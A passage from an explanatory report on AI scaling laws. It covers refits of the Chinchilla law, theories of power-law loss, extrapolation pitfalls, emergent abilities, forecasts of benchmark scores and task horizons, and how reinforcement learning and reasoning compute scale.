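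The corrected formula also changes the worked example, giving 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 for ten times the compute. The reducible part now falls by about a third, but it is smaller to begin with, since Chinchilla is 0.16 nats above the floor instead of the original formula's 0.25. Nobody can measure the floor directly, and the estimate of it rose from 1.82 to 1.89 when Besiroglu and colleagues put back five unusual runs that they had excluded. Estimates of the remaining room for improvement therefore depend heavily on details of the fit.

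The best ratio for much larger models is also uncertain. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. One reason is that loss changes little near the best ratio. By the corrected formula, a model with a third of Chinchilla's parameters and three times its data would have had a loss only 0.013 nats higher, though a model at the twenty-to-one ratio could have reached that same loss with about 36% less compute. A developer may still choose the smaller model because it takes about a third as much compute to run, and the twenty-to-one rule accounts only for training compute.

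### Explanations of the power law

No established theory predicts these curves. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that researchers have found similar laws for images, video and mathematics, but says it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law. Some existing explanations apply to simpler measures of error and are hard to extend to the loss used for language models.

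One family of theories starts from the structure of the data. It assumes that the examples lie near a surface with d independent directions of variation. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into roughly N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network approximates the right answer linearly within each patch, its error shrinks as the square of the width and the loss as the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan worked out this version, which predicts that the loss falls faster for data with fewer directions of variation. It also fits the finding that the network's shape hardly matters.

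It is hard to count the directions in ordinary text. An exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 of them and an exponent of 0.34 about 12, and which exponent is chosen depends largely on whether the fitted formula has a floor. A theory that predicts the exponent in advance is easier to test. *Scaling Laws*, a short introduction to the subject, describes 2026 work by Cagnetta and colleagues that derives the data exponent from measurable statistics of the text.

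Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different theory, the quantization model. They suppose that a network learns many small, separate skills, such as closing a bracket or continuing a numbered list, starting with the most frequently useful. If the usefulness of the k-th skill falls off as k^(−(α+1)), the loss that remains after the network has learned n skills is the sum over all the rarer ones, which is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the loss follows a power law in N with exponent α. The theory also predicts that the network acquires individual skills abruptly, while the total loss falls smoothly because it averages over many skills.

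For data, the model needs to see enough examples of a skill to learn it, and rare skills need more text. Working this through gives a data exponent of α/(1+α), which must be smaller than the parameter exponent. Here the choice of fit matters again:

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent predicted | Data exponent fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
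| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

The prediction fit the original Chinchilla numbers reasonably well, but it misses the corrected ones by more than four times the statistical uncertainty. The corrected numbers put the data exponent slightly above the parameter exponent. The theory could survive, because the mismatch may come from its simplifying assumptions. Some skills surely need more parameters than others, and many build on earlier ones. But the theory also explains one power law by assuming another, in how useful skills are. That assumption is plausible for language, since word frequencies approximately follow a power law.

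In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu proposes an explanation based on the network's internal structure. A language model has to represent many more features of text than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. The loss from this interference falls in inverse proportion to the network's width. Additional layers reduce the error mainly by averaging. The number of parameters, N, grows with the depth times the square of the width. If developers increase depth and width in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss inversely proportional to width falls as N^(−1/3). That is very close to the exponents of 0.34 and 0.348 in the two versions of the Chinchilla formula. The match is encouraging, but several theories can produce an exponent of this size. Changing width and depth separately and finding the loss the theory predicts would be stronger evidence.

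### Errors in fitting and extrapolation

Without an accepted theory, the case for extending a curve rests on how well it fits the data. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as essentially about dividing scarce compute between model size and data, and includes a section, with a toy simulation, on how tricky they are to fit. The two best-known laws proved hard to fit, and the wider literature has similar problems. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li et al.) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 used a power law, and most left out details that another team would need to reproduce the result.

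*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the method of fixed budgets, in which researchers usually estimate the best model size for each compute budget by fitting a parabola to the curve of loss against model size. The real curve generally isn't symmetric like a parabola, so the estimate can be biased even on artificial data without noise. On published data for Meta's Llama 3, the bias would make the model too small and waste about 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly $1.4 million. A large company could easily afford that, and the bias doesn't undermine the claim that loss falls with compute.

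Long extrapolation is riskier because formulas that agree over the measured range can diverge beyond it. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* compares the 2020 Kaplan law, in which loss approaches zero as compute grows, with the Chinchilla formula, in which loss levels off at a floor of 1.69 nats. If one ignores differences in text and tokenization, the Kaplan law falls below that floor at about 7 × 10²³ operations, barely more than Chinchilla's own training used. The two curves nearly coincide between about 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations, but at Chinchilla's compute the Kaplan law gives 1.71 nats and the Chinchilla formula gives 1.94.

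*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which is based on more than 1,000 fitted laws, found that predictions are generally most accurate when they come from models close in size to the target. Models that differ only in their random starting values reach noticeably different losses, so several small models sometimes give better predictions than one large one. The paper recommends using losses from the middle of training runs as well as the end. This practice misled Kaplan's team, so it evidently works only if the fit handles the learning rate properly.

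### When data runs short

Both laws come from experiments in which fresh text was plentiful. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model on less than one full pass over their dataset. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) identifies three faults in the Chinchilla formula when fresh text is scarce. First, the predicted loss rises without limit as the data shrinks towards nothing, although a model that has learned nothing can give every token the same probability, which means a loss of 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Second, the formula does not account for overfitting, in which a large model memorizes a small dataset and gets worse on new text. Third, it uses a single number for data, so it treats 400 billion different tokens and four passes over 100 billion tokens as equal.

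Their replacement separates the number of unique examples, D, from the total number seen in training, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three parts of h account for a model that is too small, too little training, and overfitting. When h is small and every example is new, the formula behaves much like Chinchilla's. The loss levels off at L₀ when h is large.

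Bryant and Liu tested the formula on four sets of their own experiments and five published collections of language-model runs. They fitted each competing formula to some of the runs and used it to predict the rest, which were the runs with the most compute in one test and those with the most training data in another. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons, and the best rival's error was larger by a median factor of 1.5. Their formula has eight adjustable constants and Chinchilla's has five. Extra constants make it easier to fit known data, but these errors were measured on runs left out of the fit.

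The older formula's typical error in predicting the loss of the runs that used the most compute was 2.3% on Chinchilla's own data and 9.3% on a collection in which models trained on repeated text. For a loss near 2, an error of 2.3% is about 0.05 nats, as much as the second tenfold increase in the worked example would gain, so a line that fits almost perfectly on logarithmic axes can still be a poor guide to how much the next large increase in compute will lower the loss.

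Bryant and Liu's new formula implies that for any fixed amount of unique data there is a best model size, beyond which performance gets worse even with unlimited compute. This may not hold for models far larger than those tested. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews a phenomenon called double descent, in which error rises as a model becomes large enough to memorize its data, then falls again as the model grows further. The formula doesn't allow for this second fall. The paper's worked example fits polynomials to a simple curve, so it doesn't show that large language models would behave the same way.

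If data is free, Bryant and Liu's method divides a developer's budget the same way Chinchilla does. As data becomes more expensive, the best split shifts toward a smaller dataset and more passes over it. This matters more as fresh web text runs out.

### The range over which the loss claim holds

The claim that prediction error falls steadily with scale has strong support for transformers trained by one recipe on one kind of text. Kaplan and colleagues found steady trends over about six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute, though only a little over two in data. The largest budget in the Chinchilla study's fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10²¹ operations. Its recommendation for dividing compute between parameters and data held beyond that range, improving on existing practice at nearly 200 times that amount. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and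 colleagues, 2026) concluded that additional compute for initial training was still improving models' capabilities.

The constants in a scaling law hold only for the training recipe that produced them, including the optimizer and the data mix. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that several kinds of model often depart from the standard laws, including sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and models that look up documents. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* emphasizes that the clear laws relate model size and quantity of data to loss on text from the same distribution as the training data.

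## Whether lower error brings predictable new abilities

A scaling law forecasts average loss, which can fall smoothly while individual abilities change in very different ways. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 where a smaller one gave it 0.1. The loss falls by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, on those tokens, but by only about 0.002 nats over the whole text. Ten times Chinchilla's compute should lower the average loss by about 0.05 nats. The gain in arithmetic would account for only about 4% of that, so a developer who tracked only average loss would not notice that the model had gone from usually getting sums wrong to usually getting them right.

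The exam results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show how uneven the changes can be. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10%. On an English literature exam, both scored 2 out of 5. In a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the score doubled from 30 to 60 out of 150 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in the version for younger students it fell from 36 to 30. OpenAI attributed the exam results mainly to pretraining, so later training probably does not explain the pattern.

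### Abilities that appear suddenly

The most awkward cases for forecasting are abilities that seem to come from nowhere. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart, scores stay near chance while compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then climb steeply, so nobody could have forecast the climb by extending the line through the smaller models. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples, including these:

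| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

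The scale at which an ability appears varies between models, and better training data can lower it. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. Some techniques also start to help only at a certain scale. For example, asking a model to write out intermediate steps began to beat asking for a direct answer only at about 10²³ training operations.

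GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test at any size when it had one example to learn from. Brown and colleagues suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same general kind of design as GPT-3, and the ability appeared between 62 and 540 billion parameters. The diagnosis was reasonable but wrong, since more scale was enough. This supports the claim that lower error brings new abilities, but the loss curve had been little help in predicting the size at which this one would appear.

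### How scoring can produce a jump

Many of these jumps may say more about the tests than about the models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, pointed out that a smooth improvement can look abrupt if researchers give no partial credit. If the loss per token is L, the probability of getting a token right is p = e^(−L), which rises smoothly as L falls. But when an answer has n tokens and all of them must be right, the chance of success is roughly pⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens:

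| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Counting wrong tokens shows steady progress down the table, while counting only perfect answers shows almost none, then a steep rise. Small tests make the effect worse. On a test of 100 questions, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will most likely score zero, so a rare ability looks absent. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but the curves it produces closely resemble the published ones.

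Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the apparent jumps came from how ability was measured, using two well-known examples of emergence, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they scored the GPT-3 models' answers by the number of corrections each needed, the jump disappeared. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many research groups. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had listed there occurred under two scoring rules. One accepts only an exact match with the right text, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell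 below a cutoff they had chosen.

They concluded that some of the reported cases were products of the analysis, not that emergence never happens. Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation and found it incomplete. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores were still at chance. But a lack of partial credit cannot explain a jump on tasks where the answer is a single choice from a list.

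For those tasks Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). A lower score is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) objects that this score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 70% on the first option and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it becomes less confident and puts 25% on each option, its score improves to 0.75, though it still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A smooth curve on this measure may therefore hide a real change from not knowing to knowing.

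Du and colleagues propose tying emergence to loss instead of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that some abilities appear once pretraining loss falls past a tipping point, which remains even when ability is measured on a continuous scale. If they are right, ability is more closely linked to loss than to size, which supports the claim that lower error brings new abilities. But researchers can't yet use this link to forecast those abilities, because they locate the tipping point only after some model has crossed it.

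Another, more practical reply is that some users need the whole answer to be correct. Nine correct digits of a ten-digit account number are useless, and a program with one wrong token may not run at all. For these users, the move from 11% to 90% is a new ability, however smoothly the accuracy per token was rising. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this when they write that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences. The two positions are compatible, since anyone who had measured p in smaller models and knew n could have predicted this jump, but its effects on the user would have been just as sudden. Safety researchers worry about jumps because a dangerous ability may also be useless until nearly every step works.

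### Forecasting task scores

If jumps are often predictable in principle, developers should be able to forecast scores before they train a model. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4. Its researchers first predicted the final loss on a body of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate. They then predicted how often GPT-4 would pass HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. They assumed that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over the problems, falls as a power of compute:

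−mean(log pass rate) = α / C^k.

Averaging logarithms fits the earlier argument about multiplying probabilities, because small models' very low pass rates are still informative on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was again very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts were almost as accurate for four of the other groups, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

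This is good evidence that a useful skill can follow a law across three orders of magnitude. However, the forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only if every smaller model solves a problem at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It is therefore useful for abilities that small models already have weakly, and least informative about new ones. OpenAI also found that its earlier models got worse with size at judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

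HumanEval may also have been a favourable case. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found a smooth, predictable relation between pretraining loss and score on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to fit, or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up mattered too. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean law in another. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices and somewhat different models. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better results at a given loss. On one reading test, however, the trend was hidden only because the models being compared had losses that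 were too similar, and it appeared when the range was widened. Lourie and colleagues also relied on models from only two projects, and they expect better methods to make some tasks more predictable.

Abilities are hard to predict partly because a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model is better at predicting the correct text, as a scaling law would lead one to expect, but it gets the question wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this effect through five families of models and twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On a science exam, the log probability of the right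 answer was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% once they compared the right answer with the alternatives, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Other results are more favourable to forecasting. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law as training compute increases. The results probably disagree partly because some experimenters hold more fixed than others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, says that scaling laws for individual tasks have a mixed record, but it cites a finding that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities, even if their size, design and tokenizer differ. A developer who changes only the scale can therefore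 hope for a usable forecast, but an outsider comparing models from different companies cannot expect one.

Scores on the irregular tasks can also be predicted to some extent. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts scores from a model's results so far and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming any formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Developers can use forecasts like this to estimate a model's score on an existing test, but not to predict an ability for which no test exists.

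### Task length, and an index of many tests

Averages over many tasks tend to be smoother than results on single tasks, and the best-known charts of AI progress are averages of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. For each model, METR fits a curve of success against task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would take, and models usually finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are tidier than most real work.

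The all-or-nothing arithmetic suggests why horizons might grow exponentially. If a task is a chain of n steps and any mistake ruins it, a model succeeds half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, or

n ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

With 99% accuracy per step, the horizon is about 69 steps, and with 99.5% it is about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate halved at regular intervals, the horizon would double at the same intervals. Real performance varies more from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of similar length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips alone would not produce that pattern, so GPT-5 must also have lacked some particular skills.

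The speed of the trend depends on where one starts counting. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from January, gives these doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

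Even people who follow the trend closely have guessed too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. The uncertainty range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test suite. In January, METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had to estimate the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks to deal with this.

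Two re-analyses help show which parts of METR's time horizon trend are reliable. The pseudonymous post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent growth more impressive than the earlier growth and is a reason not to treat every doubling as an equal step.

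The bigger doubt is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons on tasks inside OpenAI and Google with those the METR trend would imply for the same models. At a success rate of 80%, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the implied horizons from another index instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But this probably doesn't explain such a large gap, which fits METR's finding that scores drop substantially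 when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it.

Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one number by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Its units are arbitrary, and the rate of change is more informative than the level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have advanced on this index about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

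### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring economic usefulness. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

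This looks like emergence, but the scoring rule may again explain much of it, since a client either accepts a project or doesn't. If a typical project consisted of 50 steps that all had to succeed, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would require the error rate per step to fall from about 7% to a little under 2%. That fourfold improvement in reliability is large for one year but far less mysterious than a sixteenfold rise in the score, although the sixteenfold rise is what matters to freelancers and their clients.

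### Why a trend over time is not a scaling law

All three measures have risen quickly, and people often cite them as evidence that scaling works. But their charts plot them against time, while a scaling law uses parameters, data or compute. From one year to the next, developers change the pretraining compute, the data, the later training, the reasoning time and the software that lets a model use tools. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can shift task scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute.

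Suppose that compute and time horizons both double every six months. Horizons might be proportional to compute, or better training methods might cause most of the growth in horizons while compute grows alongside. A chart of horizons over time would look the same in either case, but the difference would matter as soon as spending slowed. If compute were the whole cause and began to double only once a year, horizons would also double only once a year, even though the relationship between horizons and compute had not changed. If better methods were the cause, the trend might barely change.

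METR thinks most of the recent acceleration on Epoch's index probably comes from AI systems helping with AI research, which none of the formulas for loss include. Trends over time are good evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable, but weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from scale.

### Technical gain and economic value

Even a correct forecast of ability leaves open whether the ability is worth its cost. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, put prices on an earlier generation of scaling laws by estimating how often a model's computer programs would work at different computing budgets:

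| Computing budget | Programs that work |
|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% |
| $100 million | about 75% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 90% |

The first tenfold increase in spending removes more than a quarter of the failures. Halving the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes a thousand times as much money. But CSET observed that the best results at the time already exceeded all of these figures, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models. It also noted that a small improvement might be enough to make a valuable or dangerous use possible, so the price per percentage point could be a poor guide to what the spending achieves.

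OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a technical success that did not pay off commercially. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model, and its researchers said it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. It was expensive to run, and OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8, said it matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many important tasks, and announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4.5 in July.

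GPT-4.5's loss had followed the predicted curve, so its withdrawal was not evidence against the claim about loss. The further assumption, that a predictable improvement would be worth its price, failed because cheaper models could do most of the same work. By then, models that used extra computation to reason before answering were also well ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics.

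## Scaling reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

The reasoning models that pulled ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics owed their lead to computation used for RL and for reasoning before an answer, two inputs that the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 leave out. OpenAI publicly argued for both in September 2024 with o1, a model it had trained by RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, against training compute in one chart and compute used while answering in another. Compute is on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy in each chart rises roughly in a straight line, so every tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

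On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Gains like these must eventually level off, since no model can score above 100%.

### One training step

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes the training in unusual detail. For a mathematics problem, one step goes roughly like this:

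1. The model writes 16 attempts. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them succeed, the training program drops the problem.
2. Otherwise the model continues to 128 attempts. A program or an AI judge compares each final answer with the known one, and the problem stays in only if between 10% and 80% are right.
3. Each attempt receives a reward, mainly for a correct answer, minus a penalty for length. The penalty is weaker on hard problems, which leaves the model room to reason for longer.
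4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the parameters to make every token of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of one with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts are right, and the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only 13 were right, each right attempt would have an advantage of +2.97. If all 128 were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. RL on language models therefore has to start from a pretrained model, because a network with random parameters would almost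 never produce a correct solution.

The signal is also crude, because a solution of 10,000 tokens receives a single score that applies equally to its good and bad steps, while pretraining supplies a right answer for every token. But RL doesn't require anyone to write out reasoning for the model to copy. Microsoft AI started RL on a model that had seen no examples of such reasoning, and gradually raised the cap on the model's answers from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

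### One long answer

A model that immediately answers how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 might add the 333 multiples of 3 to the 200 multiples of 5 and reply 533. A reasoning model can write down the same sum and then test the method on the numbers from 1 to 15. The method gives 5 + 3 = 8, but listing the numbers gives only seven: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15. The model identifies that it counted 15 twice, subtracts the 66 multiples of 15, and answers 467. Its parameters don't change during this process, but each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can use its own intermediate results.

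This takes compute in proportion to length. Microsoft AI's model uses about 35 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes roughly two operations, so each token takes about 7 × 10¹⁰. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations, and one of 30,000 tokens takes 60 times as many, not counting the extra operations needed to relate each new token to a longer preceding text.

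### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) on finding out whether developers can forecast the gains from RL. Their main experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at these that were right. It followed an S-shaped curve,

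R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the RL compute, R₀ the starting pass rate, and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which half the total gain has arrived, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. More compute after that achieves almost nothing.

The ceiling in RL depends heavily on the method, whereas the limit in the Chinchilla formula is mostly a property of the text. Calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches, longer reasoning and a larger model also raised it. Many popular refinements only changed how fast the run approached the ceiling, and some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings.

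In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000. Such a forecast is useful to a developer, but it covered only one doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

Companies have reported trends closer to a straight line. Microsoft AI describes gains proportional to the logarithm of training over thousands of steps, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports smooth improvement, including on tasks outside the training set. These results can be consistent with an S-curve, because its middle is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs and found the fits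 were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and coding levelled off. Forecasts from the early fits predicted later performance well on mathematics but less reliably on coding and planning.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for a given amount of training compute follows a power law, as do settings such as the learning rate. The Chinchilla paper answered the same question about model size for pretraining.

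### New strategies or better use of old ones

If RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, then pretraining limits what RL can achieve. Researchers test this by allowing many attempts at each problem and counting a success if any of them is right. Cheng and colleagues found that after RL a model often did better with one attempt but worse with 1,024, especially in mathematics. It solved some problems more reliably but stopped finding solutions to others that it had previously solved only rarely. But on a puzzle task called BoxNet, where the original model seldom succeeded, RL on mathematics raised one model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

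They also compared the strategies behind 3,840 answers. The trained model used fewer different strategies per question than the original model (2.66 on average, compared with 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of RL, success over many attempts can increase without any new strategies.

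The effects of RL are easier to examine in chess, because a program can check each move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human games and then applied RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never made, though it also reinforced wrong ones. In practice, getting a model to usually find a solution it once found one time in a thousand may matter as much as getting it to find a new one.

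### How much of the gain came from longer answers

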